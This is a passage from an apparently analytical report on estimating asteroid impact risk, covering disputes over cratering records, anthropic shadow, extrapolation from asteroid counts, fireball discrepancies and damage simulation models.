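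Bailer-Jones (2011), in *Bayesian time series analysis of terrestrial impact cratering*, found statistical errors in many studies of whether impacts are periodic. A common error was to show that the crater ages were unlikely under one model of random impacts and conclude that impacts must be periodic. A third model, such as a steady trend, may explain the ages better than either. Dating errors also make a cycle hard to detect. The Logancha crater in Siberia is 40 million years old, give or take 20 million, and Wells Creek in Tennessee is 200 million, give or take 100 million. In a 30-million-year cycle, an error of 15 million years would move a crater from a peak to a trough.

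Bailer-Jones instead compared several models in which the probability of an impact is constant, changes steadily or rises and falls in a cycle. For each crater, the calculation averages the model's probability over the range of ages the crater might have, so a poorly dated crater has little influence. Multiplying the results for all the craters gives the likelihood of the whole record for one choice of period and phase.

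The next step is to average this likelihood over all the periods and phases considered. Some period will nearly always fit a small set of ages well, so judging a model by its best fit would favour cycles, whereas the average also includes the periods that fit badly. The ratio of two models' averages is called the Bayes factor, and Bailer-Jones treated a factor above 10 as significant.

The cyclical model did badly on every set of craters. For craters at least 5 km wide from the past 250 million years, the best model was one in which the number of craters declines steadily with age. This trend is probably due to erosion and incomplete discovery rather than an increase in impacts, because the 18 craters wider than 35 km, which are less vulnerable to erosion, fitted a constant rate best over 400 million years. However, eighteen craters are too few to exclude a modest change in the rate, and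 Bailer-Jones acknowledges that a weak cycle on top of a constant rate would be harder to detect.

Erosion removes craters on Earth, but large craters on the Moon last for billions of years. Because the same population of asteroids hits both bodies, scientists commonly use the lunar record as a proxy for the Earth's, as *Earth's Impact Events Through Geologic Time* explains. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, used the lunar record to examine why the Earth has so few old craters. They concluded that the impact rate on both bodies rose by a factor of 2.6 about 290 million years ago.

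Mazrouei and colleagues dated the lunar craters by the rocks around them. A large impact throws out blocks a metre or more across, which stay warm during the lunar night while the surrounding soil cools. Tiny impacts and the daily cycle of heating and cooling gradually break the blocks up. The researchers used night-time temperatures from a NASA spacecraft to estimate the rock cover around 111 craters at least 10 km wide, and calibrated the method with nine craters of known age. In their fitted curve, rock cover is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of age, so a crater with half the rock cover of another is about four times as old. A 10% error in rock cover therefore changes the estimated age by about 20%.

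Estimated from the lunar craters alone, the rate rose by a factor of 2.1, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 20.6, at some point between 220 and 770 million years ago. Mazrouei and colleagues reached the factor of 2.6, with an interval from 1.7 to 4.7, by adding 38 craters on the Earth. This result is more precise, but it depends on showing that erosion did not remove many of the Earth's older craters.

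Their evidence for this comes from kimberlite pipes, carrot-shaped volcanic structures 1 to 2 km deep that often occur in the same stable regions as craters. Many pipes have survived from the past 650 million years, which suggests that erosion removed less than 1 km of rock from most of these regions. A crater 20 km wide is about 2 km deep, so it should have survived too.

Hergarten, Wulf and Kenkmann (2019), in *Comment on “Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic”*, disagreed, arguing that erosion can explain the apparent rise on Earth and that the rise on the Moon may be an artefact of the calibration. Ipatov, Feoktistova and Svettsov (2020), in *Number of Near-Earth Objects and Formation of Lunar Craters*, explain that nine craters may be too few to show that rock cover follows the chosen curve rather than an exponential one. The ages of all the other craters depend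 on that curve, so the wrong curve could make a constant rate look like a rise. Mazrouei and colleagues defended their model in a reply.

Another check uses the number of young lunar craters instead of their exact ages. Ipatov and colleagues give the average width of a large lunar crater, in kilometres, as

3.2 × d^0.92 × U^0.52

where d is the asteroid's diameter in kilometres and U is its speed in kilometres a second. At 19.3 km a second, a typical speed for impacts on the Moon, a 1 km asteroid makes a crater about 15 km wide. About 22 asteroids hit the Earth for each one that hits the Moon.

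The two estimates given earlier imply that asteroids larger than 1 km hit the Earth once every 500,000 to 700,000 years. If this rate had been constant for 1.1 billion years, the Moon should have gained 70 to 100 craters at least 15 km wide in that time. If the rate had been 2.6 times lower until 290 million years ago, the Moon should have gained 40 to 55. One of the catalogues that Ipatov and colleagues used lists 53 such craters.

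This appears to support a rise, but only if the catalogue is complete. Ipatov and colleagues point out that known young craters of this size are at least twice as densely packed on the Moon's dark plains as elsewhere. Asteroids should hit both kinds of terrain about equally often, so many young craters outside the plains may be missing from the catalogue. They conclude that the evidence is compatible with either a rise or a constant rate.

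Other studies have not settled whether the impact rate has changed. Lagain, Kreslavsky and colleagues (2021) examined Mars as well as the Earth and the Moon in *Has the impact flux of small and large asteroids varied through time*. They dated 521 Martian craters and found a constant rate over 600 million years, according to *Mars 'asteroid showers' have stayed steady over 600 million years*. Joshua Bandfield of the Space Science Institute told Quanta Magazine he would bet a lot of money that the rate had changed, but questioned how precisely anyone could tell.

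*Asteroid shower on the Earth-Moon system immediately before the Cryogenian period* proposes a constant impact rate interrupted by a burst about 800 million years ago, with impacts at 23 times the usual rate for 30 million years. Such a burst would produce as many impacts as 690 million years at the usual rate. It would make a 3-billion-year average about 22% higher than the usual rate.

The dispute has only a modest effect on a forecast for the next century. If the 2.6-fold rise is real, today's rate is about 1.8 times the average of the past billion years. Using that average would be a smaller error than many in the previous section, and a forecaster can avoid it by using only the more recent craters. Assuming that the rate is still rising would be a worse mistake. Mazrouei and colleagues suggest that the break-up of one or more large asteroids caused the rise, and that the number of impacts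 reached its new level over tens of millions of years, perhaps declining later.

### Histories that nobody could have observed

Some impacts may be missing from our past because nobody would be here to notice if they had happened. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes the historical record a biased guide to the worst catastrophes.

The argument works as follows. Suppose a catastrophe had a probability P of happening in some past period, and that observers would exist today with probability Q if it did happen. If it didn't happen, assume that observers certainly exist. The share of all possible histories with observers is then 1 − P + PQ, and the share with both observers and a catastrophe is PQ. The probability that observers find the catastrophe in their past is therefore

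PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to 9%. Half of all planets like ours would suffer the catastrophe, but only one in eleven surviving civilisations would find it in its record. If Q is zero, no surviving civilisation would find the catastrophe in its record, whatever the true rate.

The size of the effect depends on Q. Tunguska had practically no chance of ending humanity, so the formula returns P. For asteroids larger than 1 km, P over 5,000 years is about 1%. Even if one in ten such impacts would have left nobody to study the record, the formula gives 0.9%. The bias is therefore negligible for most impacts that a survey is likely to prevent, and it could be large only for impacts big enough to cause extinction.

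The Moon's record of large impacts is free of this bias, because an impact there does not kill anyone on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues considered using this record but thought it impractical. Scientists could not then date a large set of lunar craters precisely, and most of the largest craters come from an exceptional period of bombardment about 4 billion years ago.

The first of these difficulties is smaller now that Mazrouei and colleagues have dated 111 craters, though the accuracy of their dates is disputed. They also found that craters at least 20 km wide have very similar relative sizes on the Earth and the Moon. If the anthropic shadow were strong, the largest craters should be underrepresented on the Earth. But the comparison included only 38 craters on the Earth, so it is weak evidence about the very largest impacts. The telescope count largely avoids the problem because it measures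 the asteroids in orbit today, not the impacts we survived.

Philosophers have also questioned whether the bias exists. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that we could not discover a past catastrophe that permanently wiped out life on Earth, but argues that this does not bias estimates from the historical record. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post, also argues against adjusting for the effect, though its author calls the conclusion extremely uncertain.

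Whether a record with no fatal catastrophes is evidence of a low rate depends on whether our own existence counts as evidence. Suppose two rates are equally plausible, one with a 90% chance of a fatal catastrophe in the past and the other with a 10% chance. A naive estimate from the clean record favours the low rate by nine to one. According to the anthropic shadow argument, the record favours neither rate, because every observer sees a clean record under both. But observers were nine times as likely to exist under the low rate, so if our existence counts as evidence, the odds return to nine to one and the naive estimate is correct.

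Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still holds that survival bias may lead humanity to underestimate the rate of natural global catastrophes. A forecaster can estimate the asteroid risk without settling this question, by deriving the impact rate from the count of asteroids.

### Lines fitted to common events

Small asteroids are far more numerous than large ones, so a forecaster may want to fit a line to the counts of small ones and extend it to larger sizes. The usual choice is a power law, in which the number of objects larger than a diameter D is proportional to D^s. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line with slope s. If the slope is −3, doubling D divides the number by eight.

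Stokes and colleagues found that one slope was not enough. In the population they used to simulate surveys, the slope is −3.2 below 70 m, −1.6 between 70 m and 1.5 km, and −2.75 above 1.5 km. Their separate table of the population has 114,000 objects larger than 63 m. Extending the small-object slope from there to 1 km gives

114,000 × (1,000/63)^(−3.2) ≈ 16

The table has 934 objects larger than 1 km, so the extended line is too low by a factor of 57. A forecaster who relied on it would turn an impact rate of one in 500,000 years into one in about 29 million. The middle slope also fails outside its own range, in both directions:

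| Slope | Starting point | Extended to | Predicted number | Number in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.2 | 114,000 objects above 63 m | 1 km | 16 | 934 |
| −1.6 | 934 objects above 1 km | 20 m | 490,000 | 5.2 million |
| −1.6 | 393 objects above 1.6 km | 7.9 km | 30 | 6 |

Brown and colleagues' line for fireballs overestimates the rate of 1 km impacts, while the line in the first row underestimates it. An asteroid 1 km across has an energy of about 51,000 megatons at the density and speed that Stokes and colleagues assume. The fireball line gives one impact of this energy in about 52,000 years, almost ten times the rate from the count. The two lines, both fitted to small objects, give rates for 1 km impacts that differ by a factor of more than 500.

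Even when the slope is constant, a small error in it makes the prediction less accurate the further the trend is extended. If the slope is wrong by 0.14, the predicted number is wrong by a factor of 1.4 after a tenfold change in diameter and 1.9 after a hundredfold change. Stokes and colleagues quote an uncertainty of this size for the slope astronomers derived from NEOWISE, a NASA infrared survey. The sample included only four objects smaller than 100 m, and the astronomers did not try to estimate a slope below that size.

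A forecaster can test a trend line by fitting it to part of the data and checking its predictions against the rest. This works for asteroids because telescopes have found most of the large ones. Without such data, a forecaster who extends a line should at least show how much the result changes under other plausible slopes.

### What a correct average leaves out

An estimate that passes all five checks still does not show which asteroids are now on course to hit the Earth. A rate of one impact by a 1 km asteroid every 500,000 years is an average over very long periods, during which asteroids follow many different orbits. Whether one hits in the next century depends on the orbits asteroids are on today.

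The National Research Council reported in 2010 that astronomers had found nearly 85% of the near-Earth objects larger than 1 km, and that none of these would threaten the Earth within the next century. By 2017 the proportion had passed 90%, and Stokes and colleagues attributed the short-term risk entirely to undiscovered objects. These discoveries did not change the long-run average impact rate, but they greatly lowered the estimated probability that an object this large would hit the Earth in the next century.

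## Estimating the impact rate from a count of the asteroids

To turn a count of the asteroids into an impact rate, a forecaster multiplies the number of objects above a stated size by the per-object impact probability, the yearly chance that one average near-Earth object hits the Earth:

impact rate = number of objects × per-object impact probability

Stokes and colleagues put this probability at 1.66 × 10⁻⁹, so an average object would hit about once in 600 million years. For their 934 objects larger than 1 km, the rate is 934 × 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ = 1.55 × 10⁻⁶ impacts a year, or one in about 645,000 years, which their summary rounds to half a million.

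Astronomers have to estimate both numbers, because neither comes straight from a telescope.

### Counting the objects nobody has found

A telescope scanning the sky detects some asteroids that are already in the catalogue and some that are new. Suppose it detects 200 asteroids of a certain brightness, and 150 of them are already known. If the telescope was equally likely to detect any asteroid of that brightness, the catalogue holds about 75% of them. If the catalogue lists 3,000 asteroids of that brightness, there are about 4,000 in total.

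Asteroids on some orbits are much easier to see. Astronomers found these first and keep detecting them, so the share of detections that are of known objects is higher than the true completeness. In 2015, Alan Harris, a member of Stokes's team, and D'Abramo worked out the difference by simulating a survey of an artificial population whose size they knew. They tracked the share of repeat detections and the completeness as the simulation ran, so they could match the simulated share to the share in real surveys and read off the completeness. Stokes and colleagues report that the share hardly differs between surveys, as long as the telescopes scan the sky without aiming at known objects.

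The method works only over a limited range of sizes. Surveys now find almost no new asteroids above 1 km, and they almost never detect a known asteroid again if its H is above 24 (a diameter below about 56 m). For fainter objects, Harris and D'Abramo took completeness to be proportional to 10^(−0.8H). An increase of 5 in H corresponds to a tenfold decrease in diameter, so completeness is proportional to the fourth power of the diameter, and halving the diameter divides it by 16. The estimated number of small asteroids is therefore a modest number of discoveries divided by a very small completeness, and any error in the completeness carries over to the estimate.

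A simulated survey also needs realistic orbits, which the catalogue cannot supply for small asteroids because it over-represents those on orbits that make them easy to see. Modellers instead start from the main asteroid belt. *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (Deam, Devillepoix and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure that recent models share. Modellers place simulated asteroids near the zones where the gravity of Jupiter and Saturn can push them out of the belt. They follow each one into near-Earth space and record how long it spends on each kind of orbit. If asteroids from one zone spend twice as long on one kind of orbit as on another, about twice as many of them should be on the first kind at any moment. The modellers then adjust each zone's contribution until the model reproduces a real survey's detections.

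Stokes and colleagues used a model by Mikael Granvik and others that has six sources of asteroids and one of comets. It gives the number of objects, N, for each combination of orbit and H. Multiplying N by the chance that a survey detects such an object gives the expected number of detections. Granvik's team fitted this product to 7,952 detections of 3,632 objects by the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona. The fit implied 1,008 ± 45 objects with an H below 17.75. The method based on repeat detections gave 934, so two rather different methods agree to within 8% on the number of the largest objects. NEOMOD, a later series of models, works similarly and extends down to objects about 10 m across.

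### Converting brightness to size

An H of 17.75 corresponds to a diameter of 1 km if the albedo is 0.14. The evidence for this albedo comes mainly from the NEOWISE infrared survey, which measured diameters more directly. Among the 415 near-Earth objects with such measurements, the median albedo was 0.147, and among the 176 larger than 1 km it was 0.126.

Using a typical albedo for every asteroid biases the conversion from H to diameter. At any given H, the asteroids are a mixture of small reflective ones and large dark ones. Because small asteroids are more numerous, a group chosen by H contains a higher proportion of reflective asteroids than a group chosen by diameter. Stokes and colleagues corrected for this by trial and error because the conversion has no exact solution.

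Stokes and colleagues' estimate of the number of objects above 1 km depended on which albedos they used. They obtained 817 with the albedos of all 415 asteroids and 902 with those of the large ones only. The NEOWISE team's own estimate was 981, give or take 19. Stokes and colleagues settled on 934, thought the true number almost certainly lay between 900 and 1,000, and advised caution about the small error bars that often accompany such estimates. At smaller sizes, the choice of conversion from brightness to size can change the number by a factor of up to 1.5, though the uncertainty in the count itself is larger.

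### Calculating the chance of a collision

Researchers usually calculate the per-object probability with a method that the astronomer Ernst Öpik introduced in 1951. An asteroid can hit the Earth only where its path crosses the Earth's, and the gravity of the planets slowly turns its orbit, so the two paths cross at some times and not at others. Öpik's method averages over all orientations of the orbit to find how often the asteroid and the Earth would be in the same place. Stokes and colleagues did this for 100,000 synthetic orbits and took the mean.

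The Earth's gravity makes it a larger target than its size suggests, because it bends the paths of passing asteroids inwards. If v is an asteroid's speed relative to the Earth before this pull takes effect, the target area is

πR² × (1 + (11.2/v)²)

where R is the Earth's radius and 11.2 km a second is the speed needed to escape from its surface. An asteroid approaching at 11.2 km a second therefore has twice the chance of hitting that the Earth's size alone would give. At 20 km a second, gravity adds only 31%.

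Öpik's method requires little computing, but it assumes that orbits turn at a steady rate and that encounters are independent. It also fails when the two orbits lie in nearly the same plane or only just touch. The alternative is to simulate the motion of many asteroids and count the collisions. In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. I*, Cheng and Scolnic (2026) simulated 6.06 million near-Earth objects larger than 10 m, drawn from the third version of NEOMOD. Five of them hit the Earth in 300 simulated years.

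Five is a small number, so Cheng and Scolnic also used the near misses. About 120,000 objects came within 1.5 million km of the Earth, the region where its gravity outweighs the Sun's. If their paths were spread evenly across this region, each object's chance of hitting is the Earth's target area divided by the area of the region. For an object approaching at 11.2 km a second, this is

2 × (6,378/1,496,000)² = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵

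Adding up the chances for all the objects gave 5.5 expected impacts, which agrees well with the five that occurred. This implies a probability of 5.5/(6.06 million × 300) = 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ per object per year. The result is nearly twice the 2017 figure and close to the 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ that Chow and Brown took from an earlier version of NEOMOD for objects about 8 m across.

An individual asteroid's chance of encountering the Earth can differ greatly from the average. The asteroid Apophis, about 400 m across, will pass close to the Earth in April 2029. In *Apophis source population and Earth encounter frequency of Apophis-like bodies* (2026), Brož, Binzel and colleagues compared it with an estimated 610 near-Earth objects from the same asteroid family that are at least as large. They found that Apophis's present orbit gives it almost 20 times the group's average encounter probability. Some member of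 the group would pass within 38,000 km of the Earth about once in 13,000 years, and Apophis alone about once in 430,000 years. These rates are long-run averages for a kind of orbit. Astronomers have tracked Apophis itself well enough to know that it will not hit the Earth in the next few centuries.

The count and the probability must therefore describe the same population. Potentially hazardous asteroids make up about 20% of near-Earth objects but include nearly all those that could hit the Earth soon, so Stokes and colleagues give them a per-object probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁹, five times the general figure of 1.66 × 10⁻⁹. Multiplying the number of hazardous asteroids by the general figure would give an impact rate five times too low.

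### Impact rates by size

The table applies the 2017 probability to the number of objects that Stokes and colleagues estimated at each size. The last column uses the Poisson formula.

| Larger than | Number of objects | Average interval between impacts | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 5.2 million | 115 years | 58% |
| 50 m | 230,000 | 2,600 years | 3.7% |
| 100 m | 37,400 | 16,000 years | 0.6% |
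| 126 m | 24,400 | 25,000 years | 0.4% |
| 316 m | 6,380 | 94,000 years | 0.1% |
| 1 km | 934 | 645,000 years | 0.016% |
| 2 km | 232 | 2.6 million years | 0.004% |

The 50 m row differs from the team's own summary, which gives half a million objects and one impact in about a thousand years. Their detailed table has half a million objects above 40 m, twice as many as above 50 m. The table's figure of one impact in 2,600 years is closer to the National Research Council's one in 2,000, and using it instead of the summary's figure lowers the chance of such an impact in a century from 9.5% to 3.7%.

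Applying one probability to every row assumes that small and large asteroids have similar orbits. Stokes and colleagues checked this by comparing modelled orbits for very faint and very bright objects and found only modest differences. More recent work on small objects found higher probabilities, which suggests that the assumption is less reliable near 10 m.

The count also leaves out long-period comets, which spend most of their time far beyond the planets. Between 1900 and mid-2016, these comets came within a tenth of the Earth-Sun distance of Earth only twice, both times in 1983, while near-Earth objects with an H below 18 did so 649 times. Long-period comets hit at about 55 km a second, compared with 23 for a typical near-Earth object, but they are less dense, so they carry only about 30% more energy than asteroids of the same size. Stokes and colleagues estimate that they account for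 about 1% of the total risk.

### An estimate based on three simulated impacts

Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, estimated the rate for objects larger than 140 m by direct simulation. They drew 5 million orbits from NEOMOD's second version, with an H between 10 and 22, and gave each asteroid a random position and orientation. They then used Horizons, JPL's service for calculating trajectories, to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the per-object probability was

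3/(5,000,000 × 150) = 4 × 10⁻⁹ a year

To estimate the total number of such asteroids, they took the 10,502 known by mid-2023 and divided by a completeness of 46%, the approximate average of three published estimates. This gave 22,800 objects and an impact rate of 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one impact every 11,000 years. Two other recent studies gave 4 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one every 25,000 years.

Most of the uncertainty comes from having only three impacts, a sample as small as any from the record of real impacts. Nugent and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by recalculating the rate for two and four impacts, which gave a range of 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This range is too narrow. When a Poisson process produces three events, the 95% interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. The corresponding impact rates are 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ a year, or one impact every 53,000 years to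 one every 3,700 years.

The interval easily includes the other studies' rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. If that rate were correct, the simulation would have produced 1.3 impacts on average, and three or more about 15% of the time. The apparent doubling of the risk is therefore no reason to revise the lower estimates. The uncertainty in completeness is minor by comparison. The three published estimates range from 38% to 55%, which would put the number of asteroids between 19,100 and 27,600.

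More computing would narrow the interval only slowly, because the relative error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of impacts. Reducing the error to about 10% would require 100 impacts, which at the 2017 probability means simulating 400 million asteroids over the same 150 years. The project was a semester's work for six undergraduates, and its 5 million asteroids had already taken about 780 hours of queries. Using near misses, as Cheng and Scolnic do, improves precision with much less computing.

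Nugent and colleagues also collected earlier estimates for objects of roughly this size:

| Year of estimate | Smallest object | Impacts a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Not stated | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 1958 | 130 m | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,000 years |
| 1993 | 140 m | About 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| 1997 | 140 m | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 years |
| 2018 | 140 m | About 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
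| 2021 | 140 m | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 years |
| 2024 | 140 m | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 25,000 years |
| 2025 | 140 m | 9.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11,000 years |

Öpik's 1958 estimate is within 15% of those from 2021 and 2024. Nugent and colleagues conclude that the undiscovered asteroids, with the possible exception of objects from outside the solar system, probably have orbits like those of the known ones, since a large hidden group would have shown up as estimates improved. The argument has some force, but the estimates in the table differ by a factor of up to 50, and the recent ones draw on overlapping surveys. A group of asteroids that all these surveys tended to miss would not make the estimates disagree, and only a record of actual impacts could reveal it.

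### The disagreement with the fireball record

Only small asteroids hit often enough for the estimated impact rate to be compared with actual impacts. In 2017, Stokes and colleagues calculated that a population of 600 million objects would produce one impact a year. About that many objects are larger than 3 m, and the predicted rate matched the observed rate of fireballs fairly closely.

For objects around 10 m across, fireball records and telescope counts give different impact rates. The 14 fireballs that Chow and Brown found in thirty years of satellite data imply that an object larger than 7.5 m hits Earth about every two years. Telescope counts imply one such impact every 20 to 40 years, so the fireball rate is 9 to 19 times as high.

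Chance cannot explain the difference. At one impact every 20 years, the expected number in 30 years is 1.5, and the probability of 14 or more is about 8 in 10 billion. At one every 40 years, that probability is about one in 10 trillion. The result also does not depend on a single event, as the argument over Chelyabinsk did in 2013, because 13 fireballs would remain without Chelyabinsk. Either the fireballs were smaller than they seemed, or the telescope-based rate is wrong.

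Chow and Brown doubt that measurement errors explain the gap. Other researchers have found that, for well-observed fireballs, the satellite energies agree with those from sound waves and from a lightning detector on weather satellites to much better than a factor of two. The sensors can detect explosions of about 0.1 kilotons, and even the smallest of the 14 released 7 kilotons, so they are unlikely to have missed many, and any they did miss would widen the gap.

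The density of the objects matters more than Chow and Brown suggest. They point out that the diameter calculated from a given energy depends only on the cube root of density, but the number of objects rises so steeply towards smaller sizes that the rate above a fixed diameter is almost inversely proportional to the assumed density. Chow and Brown assumed 1,500 kg per cubic metre. With the 2,500 that Stokes and colleagues used, every diameter would be 16% smaller, and only six of the 14 objects would be larger than 7.5 m. The fireball rate would then be one in five years, which is four to eight times the telescope rate. If the true rate were one in 20 years, the probability of six or more impacts would be 0.4%, so chance would be a less implausible explanation, though still an unlikely one.

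The telescope rate depends on a similar assumption about albedo, for which Chow and Brown used 0.18 for small asteroids. With 0.14, each asteroid would be 13% wider, and the number above a given size would rise by about 40%. Together, the two changes would reduce the gap to a factor of three to six. Part of the gap could therefore come from the conversions, although these values are not the most likely ones, since measured densities for three asteroids of about this size range from 1,100 to 2,300 kg/m³.

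The number of small asteroids is in dispute. The population that Stokes and colleagues used to simulate surveys contains 39 million objects larger than 10 m, while the NEOMOD population that Cheng and Scolnic used contains 6 million. Multiplying each population by its study's impact probability per object gives one impact every 15 years for the first and one every 55 years for the second. The newer count therefore explains much of the gap at this size.

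### Proposed explanations

One proposal is that the asteroid count is right but the estimated impact probability per asteroid is too low. If an asteroid passes very close to a planet, the planet's gravity can pull it apart (tidal disruption). The fragments tend to have orbits like the Earth's, which makes them more likely to hit it. A small group of these fragments could cause most impacts while adding little to the count.

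Chow and Brown tested this in several ways. If the break-up happened within about the last 10,000 years, the fragments should still have similar orbits. The satellites do not measure direction and speed precisely, so Chow and Brown generated 1,000 possible orbits for each object, consistent with the likely errors. They compared these with one another and with the orbits of 295 small asteroids that telescopes had observed well. No two objects had orbits similar enough to suggest a common origin.

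Older break-ups would leave a different trace, an excess of objects whose closest point to the Sun is near the orbit of Venus or Earth. Chow and Brown looked for it in the 14 large fireballs, 249 smaller ones from the satellite data, 323 recorded by European cameras and about 100,000 faint meteors. Only the 249 smaller satellite fireballs showed any excess there, and chance would often produce one as large. The 14 large objects were too few to support a conclusion.

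The impact probabilities of the 14 objects also provide a test. Their median was twice the average that NEOMOD assumes, but some excess is expected because asteroids with a high impact probability are more likely to be among those that hit the Earth. For example, if half of all asteroids had a relative impact probability of 1 and the other half 3, the average would be 2 for all asteroids but 2.5 for impactors. After allowing for this, Chow and Brown found fewer objects with very high probabilities than the orbit model predicts. The tests therefore count against a recent break-up as the main cause, but they do not rule out a modest contribution.

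In *Asteroids Impacting the Solar System Planets and the Moon. II* (2026), Cheng and Scolnic scale the 14 fireballs to a threshold of 10 m, which gives 0.22 impacts a year. Their simulations give 0.033, so the observed rate is 6.6 times the modelled one. Other fireball and infrasound records give ratios from 2.2 to 21. Cheng and Scolnic propose comets as a missing source of impacts, and suggest that those whose orbits Jupiter controls account for about half of the gap that Chow and Brown reported.

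The evidence for this is thin. Comets supply half of the modelled impacts on the Earth, all from a single simulated collision. Cheng and Scolnic counted it as five because they simulated only about a fifth of the estimated comet population. Their calculation from near misses, which is less affected by chance, gives 0.46 comet impacts in 300 years instead of five. If near misses are used for both asteroids and comets, the modelled rate drops to 0.020 a year and the observed rate is 11 times higher. The number of comets is also doubtful, because Cheng and Scolnic extended a trend from comets 2 km across down to 10 m. Stokes and colleagues cite several studies that found fewer small comets than such trends predict. Chow and Brown classify all 14 objects as probable asteroids, although six have orbits near the boundary between asteroids and comets.

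Cheng and Scolnic also considered the Taurids, a stream of debris that can produce several years of frequent fireballs when the Earth meets a dense part of it. None of the fireballs in the Earth records they examined occurred during the estimated periods of these encounters, and telescopes have not found a large number of Taurids tens of metres across. Deam and colleagues still treat the impact rate of 10 m objects as uncertain by a factor of ten.

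It is not clear how far up the size scale the disagreement extends. At 1 km, a rough check against the young lunar craters suggests that the count is accurate to within about a factor of two. No record of impacts is good enough to test the count at 140 m, so a forecast for objects of that size has to rely on the count, with an uncertainty of at least a factor of two.

For the smallest objects, a forecaster should give both rates. The chance that at least one object larger than 7.5 m will hit the Earth in the next ten years is 22% to 39% when estimated from telescope counts, and 99% when estimated from fireballs.

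## Turning an impact rate into an expected yearly loss

The expected yearly loss is the impact rate times the average damage per impact, summed over sizes:

expected yearly loss = Σ (impacts a year in a size band × average damage per impact in that band)

Damage can be measured in deaths or money. The previous section gives impact rates for objects larger than each size, so a forecaster has to take the difference between adjacent rows to get the rate for each size band. Otherwise the forecaster would count a 2 km asteroid again in every row for smaller objects.

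For example, 37,400 objects are larger than 100 m and 24,400 are larger than 126 m, so 13,000 are between those sizes. At 1.66 × 10⁻⁹ impacts per object per year, one of these hits about every 46,000 years. If such an impact kills 15,000 people on average, this size range adds 0.3 deaths a year to the expected loss. There are 702 objects between 1 and 2 km, and one hits about every 860,000 years. At an average of 380 million deaths per impact, they add about 440 deaths a year. Impacts by these larger objects are 19 times rarer, but the expected loss from them is more than a thousand times greater.

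### Simulating the damage

The average deaths in this example come from simulations by Stokes and colleagues, who followed the method in *A Probabilistic Asteroid Impact Risk Model*, by Mathias, Wheeler and Dotson. The simulations covered nearly 60 million impacts, using 56 asteroid sizes from 20 m to 10 km. For each impact, the computer picks a density, strength, speed, angle and location at random from realistic ranges. Every point on Earth's surface is equally likely, and the most likely angle is 45 degrees. In the 2017 runs, 5% of the objects were iron and the rest were stone.

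The next step is to follow the object down through the atmosphere from a height of 100 km. It breaks up when the air pressure on its front, roughly the density of the air times the square of the speed, exceeds its strength. A stone with a strength of 1 megapascal, travelling at 20 km a second, breaks where the air has a density of 0.0025 kg per cubic metre, about 43 km up. Half the mass becomes a cloud of debris, which spreads out and slows down. The other half forms two equal fragments, whose strength is

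S(fragment) = S(parent) × (parent mass / fragment mass)^α

With α = 0.2, the value for dry stone, each fragment is 32% stronger than its parent, so it falls further before it breaks. The height of the explosion is defined as the height at which the object releases energy fastest.

The blast does most of the local damage. Mathias and colleagues count everyone inside the area where it raises the air pressure by at least 4 pounds per square inch, enough to make houses collapse. They take the radius of this area, in kilometres, from nuclear tests:

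r = 2.09h − 0.449h²E^(−1/3) + 5.08E^(1/3)

where h is the height of the explosion in kilometres and E is the energy in megatons. For 10 megatons, the radius is 10.9 km for an explosion at ground level and 16.2 km for one 5 km up. Above about 14 km, the formula gives no area of this kind at all.

Heat can also kill, so the model calculates the distance at which people would suffer third-degree burns. This distance depends on the share of the energy released as heat. Estimates of this share run from 0.01% to 1%. At 0.3%, a 10-megaton explosion at ground level would cause such burns out to 5.7 km, well inside the area of blast damage. The model uses the larger of the burn and blast areas and counts the people in it from a population map with cells about 4.6 km wide at the equator. The modellers assume that survivors inside the area roughly balance deaths outside it, so "casualties" means an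 approximate number of deaths. Mathias and colleagues used a map of the population in the year 2000, which was about a quarter smaller than today's.

A 10-megaton explosion 5 km up would affect about 820 square kilometres. The Earth has about 15 people per square kilometre of land and sea, so the average toll would be about 12,000. The 2017 simulations give an average of only about 400 for a 50 m object, which has roughly this energy, because many objects of this size explode too high to do much damage. The toll also varies very widely, since most impacts kill few people or none and a small number hit cities. Nugent and colleagues note that some impacts by objects as large as 200 m affected nobody in the simulations by Mathias and colleagues.

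For impacts at sea, Stokes and colleagues added a tsunami model. They assumed that 1.5% of the energy reaching the water goes into a wave, and compared the wave's height at each stretch of coast with the height of the land. This gave about 3 deaths a year, which they regard as an upper bound. In 1993, Morrison, Chapman and Slovic had suggested in *The Impact Hazard* that tsunamis might cause hundreds of deaths a year. Later research found that airbursts transfer very little energy to ocean waves, and that even a direct hit on the water transfers only about 1%.

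The last part of the model covers global effects, such as a cooler climate that ruins harvests, which begin at 40,000 megatons. In the model, an impact of 300,000 megatons kills between 0 and 30% of humanity, with 10% most likely, and one of 10 million megatons kills between 40% and 80%, with 60% most likely. The team adapted these percentages from its 2003 study, and the model does not simulate the climate or food supplies. The estimate of global effects is the weakest part of the model, and it determines most of the expected loss.

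For each simulated impact, the model keeps only the largest of the local, tsunami and global death tolls, to avoid counting anyone twice. It then averages these tolls for each asteroid size and multiplies each average by the impact rate.

### A quarter of humanity

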